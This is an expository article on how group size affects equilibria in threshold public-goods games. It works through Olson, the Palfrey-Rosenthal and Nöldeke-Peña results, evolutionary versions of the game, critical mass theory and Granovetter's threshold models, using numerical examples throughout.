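# Group size in threshold collective-action games: when cooperation becomes the only equilibrium

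## What it takes for non-cooperation to stop being an equilibrium

A threshold collective-action game is a model of a group whose members would all benefit from some good but get it only if enough of them contribute. For example, five neighbours may share a track that any three of them could mend in a day, or a proposal may reach the ballot once a thousand residents have signed it. Game theorists use these models to study when self-interested people cooperate, and one of the oldest questions in the field is whether group size matters. Some theorists conclude that cooperation fails once a group grows too large, while others have built models in which only large groups are sure to cooperate.

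The good at stake is a public good, which Mancur Olson (1965) defined in *The Logic of Collective Action* as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group once other members have it. A good is therefore public only relative to a group. For example, a parade is a public good to people whose windows overlook the route but a private good to people who must buy a seat in the stands.

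People who contribute nothing still enjoy the good, so each member has a reason to leave contributing to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two results of this incentive. A few members may produce the good while the rest ride free, or nobody may produce it. If nobody produces it, the group suffers from the free rider problem even though no one actually rides free, since nothing has been provided for anyone to enjoy.

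Game theorists treat an outcome as stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player would gain by changing only their own. An outcome can be an equilibrium even if three players would all do better by changing together, as long as no player would do better by changing alone. In a non-cooperative equilibrium, nobody who is free to choose contributes.

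### Goods that grow with each contribution and goods that need a threshold

Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, analyse such games by listing, for each possible number of other contributors, what a player gains by contributing instead of refusing.

In the standard linear game, every contribution costs its giver c and produces an amount r, which is split evenly among all n members of the group. A member who switches to contributing therefore gains r/n − c, whatever the others do. If a contribution costs 2 and produces 6, a contributor in a group of two gets back 3, for a net gain of 1, so both members contribute. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only 1.5, for a net loss of 0.5, so nobody contributes, although all four would be better off if everyone did. A linear good thus has a critical group size,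 in this case three, at which the return equals the cost. On either side of that size there is only one equilibrium, because each member's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) introduced the threshold game that most later work builds on. Each of n players either makes a fixed contribution or does not, and the group gets the good if at least k of them contribute. In the version without refunds, contributors lose their money if the group falls short. A player is pivotal when exactly k − 1 others contribute, because only then does that player's contribution decide whether the group reaches the threshold.

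Suppose a group of five (n = 5) needs three contributors (k = 3) to produce a good worth 10 to every member, and contributing costs 4.

| Number of others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from refusing | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | −4 |

If nobody contributes, a player who starts contributing loses 4 and gains nothing, so universal refusal is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for exactly three players to contribute, because each of them gets 6 and would get 0 by stopping, while each of the other two gets 10 and would get 6 by contributing. There are ten ways to choose three players out of five, so there are ten equilibria of this kind. No other number of contributors gives an equilibrium, since any contributor could save 4 by stopping, either because one or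 two contributors are too few to provide the good or because four or five are more than it needs. These are all the equilibria in pure strategies, meaning those in which nobody chooses at random.

In a group of five that needs three contributors, everyone contributing is not an equilibrium. The group's total payoff would be 30, against 38 when three contribute, because the fourth and fifth contributions add no benefit. Cooperation in a threshold game therefore means that k people contribute, which is everyone only if k equals n. When every member's contribution is necessary, free riding is impossible and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which joining gives a higher payoff if enough others join, and staying out gives a safe, smaller one. Peña and colleagues show that universal contribution and universal refusal are then both stable, in groups of any size.

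### The lone-contributor test

Whether non-cooperation is an equilibrium depends only on the first row of the table, because when nobody contributes, a single player can deviate only by becoming the sole contributor. In every model of this kind, non-cooperation is therefore an equilibrium exactly when a player who expects no voluntary help from the others does not gain by contributing.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, note that universal refusal is an equilibrium for any threshold above 1. A lone contributor loses c and the group still misses the threshold, so the gain from contributing is −c, whatever the size of the group or the value of the good. Even if the neighbours' track were worth 10,000 to each of them, mending a third of it would waste a day. If the group grew from five people to fifty and still needed three contributors,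 the number of possible trios would rise from ten to 19,600, but universal refusal would remain an equilibrium alongside all of them. Raising the threshold in proportion to the group doesn't help either, because a lone contributor would still fall short.

Universal refusal is still an equilibrium when contributors get a refund if the group fails, though a weaker one, because a lone contributor now gains exactly zero and does equally well by refusing. In the five-person example, refunds even add failing equilibria, such as one person contributing while four refuse. The lone contributor gets the money back, and no single newcomer can bring the total to three. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that, in pure strategies, the game with refunds keeps every equilibrium of the game without them. Refunds do matter in an evolutionary version of the game, where more successful behaviour spreads through a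 large population. Peña and colleagues find that refunds make universal refusal unstable there as long as the good is worth more than the contribution, because a few contributors will occasionally meet in the same group and succeed, and they lose nothing when they fail.

When the threshold is 1, a single contributor is enough, and the game is a volunteer's dilemma. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, a player who expects no one else to contribute gains 10 − 4 = 6 by contributing, so universal refusal is not an equilibrium at any group size.

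So if k is above 1, everyone chooses at the same time, and nobody is bound to contribute, no group size rules out non-cooperation. To rule it out, a model has to add something that makes the first row positive. The good might be partly useful below the threshold, as a linear good is. Committed participants, who contribute whatever the others do, might already supply most of the contributions needed (which is why the test is limited to *voluntary* help). Or the lone contributor might expect others to follow, because they will see the contribution before they choose or because the same people will face the same choice again.

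### What "critical group size" can mean

Writers use "critical group size" to mean either the size at which non-cooperation stops being an equilibrium or the size at which cooperation does, and there may be a range of sizes in which both are equilibria. In the linear example, non-cooperation is an equilibrium only in groups of three or more, and cooperation only in groups of three or fewer. In the threshold example, groups of one or two cannot reach k, and both equilibria exist in every group of three or more.

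Nöldeke and Peña use the phrase in the second sense. They study players who cannot agree on which k of them will contribute, and who all contribute with the same probability. Their critical group size is the largest at which such players have an equilibrium with some chance of providing the good. Universal refusal is an equilibrium both above and below that size, so small groups can also fail to provide the good.

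Being the only equilibrium is a much stronger condition than being one of several. When both outcomes are equilibria, which one occurs depends on what the players expect. Someone who believes that the others will refuse does best to refuse, so if everyone believes it, everyone refuses and the belief proves correct. There may be grounds for optimism, since Cadsby and Maynes (1999) suggest that the threshold itself can serve as a focal point, a number on which players' expectations converge. But a focal number does not determine which three of the five neighbours will turn out with shovels, and in a large group the prospective contributors may resent the many who will ride free. The subgroup that could produce the good "now faces its own collective action problem", in the words of an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry on free riding.

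Whether a group reaches a cooperative equilibrium also depends on where it starts. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling looked for every possible equilibrium, while the sociologist Mark Granovetter asked where a group would end up if it began with nobody taking part. Such a group may be unable to reach a cooperative equilibrium, even a stable one. Somebody has a reason to move first only if non-cooperation is not an equilibrium.

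A group can still fail when universal refusal is not an equilibrium. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, each player would rather someone else volunteered, and if each decides at random whether to volunteer, there is some probability that nobody does. To show that cooperation is the only equilibrium, a theorist has to rule out, as equilibria, universal refusal and every other pattern in which the group falls short.

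### Olson's argument about large groups

Olson argued that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests," for three reasons. Each member of a larger group receives a smaller fraction of the total gain. Any small subset of members is also less likely to gain enough to carry the burden for everyone. Finally, a larger group costs more to organise, and it must meet those costs before it gets any of the good.

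Olson's exception is a "privileged" group, in which at least one member would gain from the good even after paying for all of it. If a member receives a fraction F of the group's total gain V, and the good costs C, the condition is FV > C. This is the lone-contributor test for a good that one person can buy. Inequality makes it easier to meet, since the owner of a vast estate may find it worthwhile to lobby alone for a cut in property tax that would save a cottager very little. Olson presumed that a privileged group would get its good, but he didn't treat this as certain, because its members might each hold back in the mistaken belief that another would pay. He doubted that they would keep making that mistake for long.

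Olson expected that groups too large for anyone to notice a single contribution, which he called "latent", would provide no collective good without coercion or private rewards for contributors. In smaller "intermediate" groups, no member would provide the good alone, but members notice what the others do and may react to it, so he thought the result was indeterminate.

The argument's reach depends on whether the members divide the benefit or each enjoy all of it. Suppose a good costs 12 and brings a fixed total benefit of 100, split equally. One member will buy it alone in a group of eight, where a share is worth 12.5, but not in a group of nine, where a share is worth about 11.1. If instead the good still costs 12 but is worth 15 to every member, regardless of group size, a lone buyer gains 3 whether the group has eight members or eight million. The buyer's fraction of the total benefit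 still shrinks as the group grows, but the total grows at the same rate, so the buyer's own benefit stays at 15. Olson's first reason therefore does not discourage a lone buyer when the benefit is undivided and the cost of the good stays fixed.

Olson recognized this in a footnote about a small privileged group that millions of people join while the cost of the good stays the same. He accepted that one member would still provide some of the good, though far less than the enlarged group needed. He called the case "empirically trivial" because he expected the goods that large groups want to cost far more than any one member would gain. He rightly declined to rescue the theory by defining a "small" group as any group that succeeds, which would have made the theory impossible to refute. His claim about large groups therefore depends on an empirical assumption about costs, and it will be wrong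 wherever that assumption is false.

In threshold games, dividing a fixed benefit among more people can also stop cooperation from being an equilibrium. If the group in the five-person example grows, the good can still be worth 50 in total and still need three contributors at a cost of 4 each. In a group of twelve, each share is worth about 4.17, so a pivotal player still gains a little by contributing. In a group of thirteen, each share is worth about 3.85, so even a pivotal player refuses, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Non-cooperation is an equilibrium in both groups.

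### What the players may not know

David Hume compared two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow with a thousand people attempting the same thing. In the passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the two succeed partly because each sees that the project will fail without him, and partly because "'tis easy for them to know each other's mind". The first reason makes the meadow a threshold game with n = k = 2. That reason alone would leave mutual refusal as an equilibrium, since a man who expects to dig alone will not dig, so the neighbours' knowledge of each other's minds has to be what rules it out.

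Players may not know four things, the first of which is what the others are doing. When everyone chooses simultaneously, no player can see the others' choices. If players choose in turn or watch each other over time, one player's contribution can change what others do later, so the first row of the table no longer gives the lone contributor's true payoff. Players may also observe inaccurately and see more or fewer contributors than there are.

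Players may not know one another's costs either. With a threshold above 1, non-cooperation can still be an equilibrium, because a player who is sure that nobody else will contribute loses by contributing, however small the cost. But not knowing the others' costs makes it harder to be sure, since some of them may have such low costs, or enjoy contributing so much, that they would contribute anyway.

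Uncertainty about the threshold can stop universal refusal from being an equilibrium. Suppose each of the five neighbours thinks there is a probability q that one person's work would be enough. A lone contributor then expects to gain 10q − 4, so universal refusal stops being an equilibrium once q exceeds 0.4, even if the job really needs three people. Uncertainty can also do harm. In *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, players must decide what to give before they know how much the good will cost. With enough uncertainty, every equilibrium provides too little of the good, and for some distributions of the cost, a very small amount of uncertainty has the same effect.

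The last thing players may not know is the group size, n. Nöldeke and Peña assume that everyone knows it, along with the threshold and the cost. If the members divide the benefit, a player who does not know n cannot tell what a share is worth. If they do not divide it and the threshold is above 1, uncertainty about n makes no difference to a lone contributor unless it also creates uncertainty about something else, such as the number of committed participants.

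## Simultaneous choice with known costs: the size beyond which nobody contributes

Strangers who choose simultaneously cannot agree on which k of them will contribute. Nöldeke and Peña therefore study the symmetric equilibria of Palfrey and Rosenthal's threshold game, those in which every player contributes with the same probability p.

The five neighbours in the earlier example need three contributors, at a cost of 4 each, for a good worth 10 to everyone. A neighbour is pivotal if exactly two of the other four contribute. If each neighbour tosses a coin, the chance of this is 37.5%, and no other probability of contributing makes it higher. Contributing therefore brings a neighbour at most 3.75 on average but costs 4, so in the only symmetric equilibrium nobody contributes. With four neighbours, the chance of being pivotal can reach 44.4%, which is worth 4.44, so some cooperation is possible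 and four is the critical size at this cost and threshold.

### The probability of being pivotal

It is convenient to set the benefit at 1 and let c stand for the cost as a fraction of it, so that the neighbours' cost is 0.4. The probability that a player is pivotal, with exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 players contributing, is

π(p) = C(n − 1, k − 1) · pᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from n − 1. A contribution is worth π(p) on average and costs c. If π(p) were higher than c, every player would contribute for certain, and if it were lower, none would. Players choose at random only when the two options are equally good, so an equilibrium with p between 0 and 1 requires π(p) = c.

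When k is more than 1 but less than n, π(p) is zero at both ends of its range. At p = 0 there is no help to complete, and at p = 1 the others pass the threshold on their own. In between, π(p) rises to a single peak at p = (k − 1)/(n − 1), where the others supply k − 1 contributions on average, and then falls. If c is below the peak, two values of p satisfy the condition, and universal refusal makes a third symmetric equilibrium. If c is above the peak, universal refusal is the only one. (If c exactly equals the peak, there are two.)

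The peak gets lower as the group grows. The average number of other contributors at the peak is always k − 1, but the actual number varies more in a larger group, so the chance that exactly k − 1 others contribute is smaller. When k exceeds 1, it is an equilibrium at every group size for nobody to contribute, so growth can only remove cooperative equilibria.

### Two contributors at a cost of 0.4

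For k = 2, the peak is at p = 1/(n − 1), and its height is ((n − 2)/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻². This height is the highest cost at which a symmetric equilibrium with some cooperation exists. It falls from 0.5 in a group of three towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as the group grows. At a cost of 0.4, cooperation is possible in a group of seven, where the limit is 0.402, but not in a group of eight, where it is 0.397.

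| Group size | Highest cost that supports cooperation | Lower equilibrium p | Higher equilibrium p | Payoff at higher p | Chance of the good at higher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.724 | 0.52 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.218 | 0.464 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 0.184 | 0.325 | 0.39 | 52% |
| 6 | 0.410 | 0.163 | 0.241 | 0.35 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.402 | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 8 | 0.397 | none | none | 0 | 0% |

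The chance of getting the good declines gradually up to the critical size, then drops from 37% to zero when one more person joins. Nöldeke and Peña illustrate the same pattern with a threshold of 6 and a cost of 0.2, where the critical size is 22.

### Why larger groups do worse

Nöldeke and Peña focus on the equilibrium with the higher p, which is the best symmetric equilibrium for every player. They prove that participation, payoffs and the chance of success at this equilibrium all fall with each extra member, up to the critical size.

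Participation falls because extra members make it more likely that the others will reach the threshold without a given player's contribution. If p stayed the same, each player's chance of being pivotal would be less than the cost c, so p must fall until that chance equals c again.

The effect on payoffs is harder to establish, because a larger group contains more potential contributors but each is less likely to contribute. In equilibrium, a player does equally well by contributing or refusing, so everyone's payoff equals a refuser's payoff, which is the probability that at least k of the others contribute. With k = 2, a refuser gets nothing if only one other person contributes or if nobody does. The equilibrium condition keeps the probability of exactly one other contributor at 0.4 in every group, but the probability that none of the others contributes rises from 0.08 in a group of three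 to 0.30 in a group of seven, so the payoff falls from 0.52 to 0.30. The general proof uses the same reasoning. As the group grows, the probability of exactly k − 1 other contributors stays at c, while every smaller number becomes more likely.

The group's chance of success equals a player's payoff plus their average cost, p times c. Both terms fall as the group grows, so the chance of success falls too.

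Hindriks and Pancs (2002) had also studied this question in *Free Riding on Altruism and Group Size*. According to Nöldeke and Peña, Hindriks and Pancs noticed the two opposing effects but called the overall effect on success "indeterminate" without working out which was stronger. They also did not specify which symmetric equilibrium they meant. Their claim is correct for the equilibrium with the lower p, where adding members can raise or reduce the chance of success. Payoffs at that equilibrium rise with group size. In the example, they rise from 0.08 in a group of three to 0.23 in a group of seven.

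The result supports Olson's view that larger groups do worse, but for a different reason. Members of a larger group find it harder to supply the right number of contributions without knowing who will act. They do not divide the benefit, and the good needs k contributions whatever the group's size.

### Costs low enough for cooperation at every size

As the group grows, the highest cost that supports cooperation falls toward a positive limit, which is about 0.37 for a threshold of 2 and 0.18 for a threshold of 6. If the cost is at or below this limit, an equilibrium with some cooperation exists however large the group is, so there is no critical size.

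In such a group, each member almost certainly refuses, but there are so many members that a few contribute anyway. The number of contributors approaches a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events that occur when many are possible but each is very unlikely. If λ is the average number of contributors and k = 2, the equilibrium condition becomes λe^(−λ) = c. At a cost of 0.2, the larger solution is λ ≈ 2.54, and the chance that at least two people contribute is about 72%, compared with 96% in a group of three. The same limit describes a game with a random number of players, if the average number is large enough.

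Palfrey and Rosenthal wrote that mixed-strategy equilibria, in which players choose at random, "disappear" as the number of players grows. Nöldeke and Peña show that each player's probability of contributing does tend to zero, but that the group's chance of success does not necessarily do so.

A larger group can bear a higher total cost and still succeed less often. With a threshold of 2 and a cost of 0.05, a group of three has an average of 2.9 contributors and gets the good 99.8% of the time. A very large group has an average of 4.5 contributors but gets the good only 94% of the time. Among sufficiently large groups, the average number of contributors rises with group size if the cost is below about 0.11 and falls if it is above. Hindriks and Pancs had concluded that it always falls, because they approximated finite groups with the Poisson distribution and ignored the approximation error,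 which is large enough to reverse the answer.

### Other thresholds

In the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough, the chance of being pivotal falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises, so there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium. Players contribute with positive probability in groups of any size, although larger groups are less likely to succeed. At a cost of 0.4, the chance that somebody volunteers is 84% in a pair and falls towards 60% as the group grows. Each player's payoff stays at 0.6, because volunteering always yields that amount.

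Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, call it paradoxical that larger groups do worse at a task that one person can do for everyone. They suggest that a large group may avoid this if a significant minority of people would like to be the one who acts, even if they believe someone else would otherwise do it. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the prediction that each person volunteers less often in larger groups, but typically not the prediction that larger groups fail more often.

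The stag hunt, in which everybody must contribute (k = n), has no critical size either, but the players need more confidence in one another as the group grows. At a cost of 0.4, a player in a pair should contribute if the other is more than 40% likely to do so. In a group of ten, each of the nine others must be more than 90% likely to contribute.

A threshold that grows in proportion to the group always produces a critical size, however small the cost. Consider the contribution probability at which a player is most likely to be decisive. Even there, the number of other contributors varies more and more as the group grows, so the chance of being decisive tends to zero. With a fixed threshold, this variation stays bounded however large the group. For example, if half the members must contribute, at a cost of 0.2, a group of 16 can sustain some cooperation in a symmetric equilibrium, but a group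 of 18 cannot. If only two contributors were needed at the same cost, a group of any size could.

Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, consider groups that can tolerate only a fixed number of people who refuse. In one of their examples, a hacker attacks an organisation only if enough employees have left an entry point open. If the group can tolerate one refusal and contributing costs 0.4, the critical size is seven, as before, but the probabilities in the table are now those of refusing. As the group grows from three to seven, each player's probability of contributing at the better equilibrium rises from 72% to 85%, but payoffs fall from 0.52 to 0.37 because the required number of contributors rises from two to six.

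### Refunds

If contributors get their money back when the group fails, they pay only when at least k − 1 others also contribute. In a symmetric equilibrium with some cooperation, the probability of being pivotal must therefore equal c times the probability that a contributor has to pay. When p is very small, a contributor who has to pay is almost certain to be pivotal, so contributing is worthwhile at any cost below 1. When p is close to 1, a contributor usually pays for a good that the others would have provided anyway. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that exactly one positive value of p satisfies the equality for every group size above k and every cost below 1.

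Refunds therefore remove the critical size. With a threshold of 2 and a cost of 0.4, each member of a group of eight contributes with a probability of about 23%, and the group gets the good 58% of the time. Without refunds, the same group would never get it. With refunds, the chance of success stays close to 48% even in a very large group.

It is also still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to contribute, though only a weak one. Nöldeke and Peña proved that participation, payoffs and the chance of success still fall as the group grows if the cost is low enough for cooperation to survive at every group size without refunds. They left open whether payoffs and the chance of success also fall at higher costs.

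### Starting points in the evolutionary version

In the evolutionary version of the game, some individuals always contribute and others never do. They meet in random groups of n, and the type that earns more becomes more common. The proportion of contributors, p, rises when π(p) is greater than c and falls when π(p) is less than c.

Without refunds, and with a threshold above 1 but below n, the equilibria found earlier are also the resting points of this process. When p is below the lower equilibrium value, contributors are pivotal too rarely for contributing to be worth its cost, and they die out. Between the two values p rises towards the higher one, and above the higher value it falls back towards it. The higher value and universal refusal are therefore both stable, and the lower value separates the starting points that lead to each.

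Nöldeke and Peña note that both values fall as the group grows, which they had proved for a wider class of games in 2018. Larger groups therefore cooperate less at the stable point, but a smaller range of starting points leads to nobody contributing. With a threshold of 2 and a cost of 0.4, contributors die out in groups of three if they start below 27.6% of the population, and in groups of seven if they start below 15.2%. In groups of eight, which exceed the critical size, they die out from any starting point.

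If the cost is too low for a critical size to exist, the boundary keeps falling towards zero as groups grow. At a cost of 0.2, it falls from 11.3% in groups of three to about 0.26% in groups of 100. A population that starts with 1% contributors therefore ends in universal refusal if it meets in threes, but if it meets in hundreds it settles at about 2.6% contributors, enough to provide the good roughly 72% of the time. As Peña and colleagues observe, in very large groups almost every starting point leads to the cooperative outcome, although hardly anybody contributes there. The opposite is true of their game with a fixed number of permitted refusals. In the example with one permitted refusal, the boundary rises from 27.6% in groups of three to 81.8% in groups of seven.

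These percentages overstate the advantage of large groups with a fixed threshold, because a given proportion of the population means more contributors in a larger group. At a cost of 0.2, the boundary is an average of 0.34 contributors per group of three and 0.26 per group of 100. At a cost of 0.4, the average required rises from 0.83 in groups of three to 1.07 in groups of seven. Large groups therefore escape a state where nobody contributes more easily if a fixed proportion of people are willing to start, but not necessarily if a fixed number are.

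### What the restriction to symmetric equilibria leaves out

The critical size applies only if players cannot take on different roles. A group of eight that needs two contributors at a cost of 0.4 each exceeds the critical size, but the game still has 28 equilibria in which exactly two players contribute, one for each possible pair. Such equilibria exist in every group larger than k. Nöldeke and Peña acknowledge that their assumption of identical roles fails when the same people meet repeatedly, because past behaviour can then show who is expected to contribute. Their analysis also requires everyone to know the common cost, and group size can have quite different effects when each player knows only their own cost.

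Myatt and Wallace (2003), in *Evolution in Teams*, allow the players to settle into different roles. One randomly chosen player at a time sees what the others are doing and chooses the best response. The number of contributors falls to exactly k if it starts above k, and to zero if it starts below k − 1. To let the group move between these outcomes, the model adds small random changes to players' costs and benefits, so that somebody occasionally contributes when it would not normally be worthwhile or leaves a successful team.

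If the players are alike on average, the long-run ratio in this model of how often exactly k people in a group of n players contribute to how often nobody does is C(n, k) · aᵏ⁻¹ · b. Here a is the odds that a player contributes when not pivotal, and b is the odds that a pivotal player contributes. If players depart from the normally better choice once in a hundred times, a is 1/99 and b is 99. When the group needs three contributors, the ratio is then about 1 to 10 in a group of five and more than 11 to 1 in a group of twenty, because five people can form only ten trios and twenty can form 1,140.

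Larger groups can therefore do better when players see one another's choices and successful teams persist. This advantage disappears as the random changes become very small, because a and b become so extreme that the number of possible teams no longer matters. The group then spends almost all its time in one outcome, which depends on the threshold, the costs and benefits, and how much each of them varies.

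Adding people can also do harm if they differ. Myatt and Wallace found that one player with unusually high costs, a "bad apple", can make an otherwise successful team fail, even though that player would rarely have been part of it. In their later paper on the problem, *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel?* (2008), success also depends on whether the players with high costs are those who value the good most.

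## Critical mass theory: why a large and varied group may contain enough starters

In most of the games described so far, the players are alike, and each new member is one more person the others can leave the work to. In real groups, some people care far more about the good than others do, or have far more to give, and a larger group is likely to contain more of these people. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell built critical mass theory on this observation. They define a critical mass as a small part of the group that makes large contributions while most members do little or nothing.

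### Goods that one member can provide

Olson thought large groups usually want goods too expensive for any one member to buy. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, agree with him about goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people who share them, but they consider such goods rare. They point out that the relevant cost is the one contributors pay. A tax loophole costs the public more if it covers a thousand companies than if it covers one, but lobbying for it may cost the same.

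One of their examples is the fee for linking a computing centre to BITNET, an early international computer network. One user has to pay the whole fee out of a research fund, and only one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money. If p is the proportion of such people in the population, a random group of n contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the probability is about 10% for a centre with ten users, 63% for one with a hundred, and practically 100% for one with a thousand.

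This is the lone-contributor test applied to people who differ. The formula gives the probability that universal refusal is not an equilibrium, but even then the centre may not get its link. A centre with a thousand users has about ten who would pay if nobody else did, and they face a volunteer's dilemma because each may wait for another to pay. Oliver and Marwell set this problem aside by assuming that each person is prepared to contribute a fixed amount. They observe that when the power fails, many people assume somebody else will phone the company, yet somebody nearly always does, and larger power cuts usually bring more calls. But a phone call costs very little, so the example is weak evidence about expensive goods.

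Group size makes no difference if the good costs so much that nobody in the population would pay for it, because p is then zero.

### Fewer contributors in a larger group

Oliver and Marwell's paradox concerns goods that several people have to buy together. Suppose the users of a computer want to buy a $125 software package together, and the average user would give $5. If every user would give the same amount, 25 of them have to contribute. If some would give more than others, a smaller number of the most generous users can buy it, and a larger group has more generous users.

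| Group size | Contributors needed if all are alike | If gifts vary a little | If gifts vary more, with a few very large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

The average gift is $5 in every case, but the largest group in the last column includes three people who would give $20 or more. The paper gives a standard deviation of $1 for both varied distributions, but the frequencies it lists for the second imply about $2.2. The smaller numbers in the last column therefore come partly from greater variation, not only from the few very large gifts.

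Universal refusal is still an equilibrium in all these groups, because nobody would pay $125 alone. The groups differ in how many people have to act together. Olson had argued that larger groups cost more to organise. Oliver and Marwell reply that the cost depends on the number of contributors, because people who only benefit do not have to be organised. A large group might need only 5% of its members' resources, while a small group might need everything its members have, or more.

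The few large contributors still have to find one another. If people in a city knew each other at random, five residents willing to give $1 million each to a geology museum would probably never meet. But Oliver and Marwell note that wealthy people tend to know other wealthy people, and that the residents whom a new expressway would harm most live near each other along its route.

Many goods cost somewhat more when more people share them, but the cost grows more slowly than the number of people. If the cost rises only slightly, almost any variation among members is enough for larger groups to do better. If it rises steeply, larger groups do worse unless their members are very unequal.

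### Accelerating and decelerating goods

Whether anyone will go first also depends on how much the first contribution achieves. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) assume that people decide one at a time, knowing how much others have already given. A production function relates the total contributed to the amount of the good, or to the chance of getting it. It is decelerating if each contribution adds less than the one before, and accelerating if each adds more.

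They illustrate the difference with calls to city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class district, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, the third raises it to 80%, and the sixth adds only two percentage points. In a poor district with little political influence, the first twenty calls bring the chance to 1%, the next twenty to 10%, and the third twenty to 90%.

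Suppose every resident values the repair at 100 times the cost of a call. In the middle-class district, the first call is worth 40 times its cost, so universal refusal is not an equilibrium. In the poor district, each of the first twenty calls is worth on average only a twentieth of its cost, so nobody calls, even though each of the last twenty would be worth about four times its cost. Accelerating goods therefore have a start-up problem. The threshold games in earlier sections are an extreme case of this problem, because only the kth contribution achieves anything.

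Decelerating goods are easier to start but harder to finish, because each contribution adds less than the one before. The most interested people tend to give first, when even people with little interest would have been willing to give. The less interested people then do not care enough to make the later, less productive contributions. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, this order reduced the total by as much as 20% to 30%, compared with having the least interested give first. A donor who offers to match small gifts is trying to get the less interested to give first.

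There may also be far more willing people than the good needs. In another of their examples, a thousand homeowners want to stop the closure of a school. Spending $10,000 on a lawyer gives a 90% chance of success, and spending another $10,000 adds only two percentage points. About 630 owners have enough at stake to contribute to the first $10,000, but none has enough at stake to contribute to the second. At $100 each, the 630 could raise $63,000, so each can hope that others will pay. Oliver and colleagues expect such groups to succeed anyway, because the good is worth so much more than a contribution. Success is certain in their basic model, because people consider only the immediate return and whoever decides first pays.

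If the legal campaign is instead an accelerating good, the first contributor needs a very large stake. Jones, one of the homeowners, stands to lose $30,000 and could give $10,000. On one accelerating curve, that gift raises the chance of saving the school by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to Jones. An owner would need about $641,000 at stake for the gift to be worthwhile. Wealth matters as well as interest, because only a large gift can reach the steep part of the curve on its own.

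Jones might still give if the gift would lead others to supply the remaining $90,000, since giving $10,000 would then save Jones $30,000. The owners could also make an all-or-none agreement, which returns everyone's money unless all the signatories pay. If the agreement covers the full $100,000, signing is worthwhile for Jones at any stake above $10,000. But as with refunds in a threshold game, someone who expects no one else to sign gains nothing by signing.

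### The crowd of 100

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) represents differences among people by giving each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. This personal threshold is different from the group's threshold, k.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to a person who will join only after the other 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there.

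In the original crowd, a riot of all 100 is the only equilibrium. The altered crowd has that equilibrium too, because everybody would keep rioting if the other 99 did, but it also has a second one in which one person riots and 99 look on. The two crowds are almost identical, and Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what a crowd does.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for action to spread to everyone. For every number L from 0 to n − 1, more than L people must have a personal threshold of L or less. At L = 0, the group needs a starter. At L = 1, it needs at least two people who will act if one other person does, which the altered crowd lacks. When the condition holds at every L, general participation is the only equilibrium.

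A small change in how much thresholds vary can affect the outcome as much as removing one person. Granovetter considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases towards 12.2, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100 because enough people now have low thresholds to bring in the rest. With much more variation, the number falls again because more people will never join.

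### How many starters a group needs

Suppose that 2% of people will start unprompted and that groups form at random. The probability that a group contains at least one starter is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for a group of ten and 87% for a group of 100. It reaches 99% at a group size of 228.

One starter is enough if everybody else will join after seeing one person act. If the others wait until five people are acting, the group needs five starters. If they wait until 5% of the group is acting, the number of starters needed grows with the group's size.

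| Group size | At least one starter | At least five starters | Starters are at least 5% of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | almost 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% | 5% |
| 228 | 99% | 48% | 0.2% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 97% | almost 0% |

Larger groups do better if people wait for a fixed number of others. They do worse if people wait for 5% of the group, because the proportion of starters in a large random group is usually close to 2%. If people waited for only 1%, a large group would be almost certain to have enough starters. Macy and Evtushenko explain that a fixed number makes sense when people ignore those who are not taking part, and a proportion makes sense when nonparticipants discourage others, for example by disapproving of them.

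In practice people differ in how many others they wait for, and a random group may have a gap anywhere in its sequence of thresholds. Granovetter imagined a city in which each threshold for joining a riot, from 0% to 99%, is equally common, and drew random crowds of 100 from it. About 37% of such crowds contain no starter, and another 14% contain one starter but nobody willing to be second. More than half therefore end with one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold.

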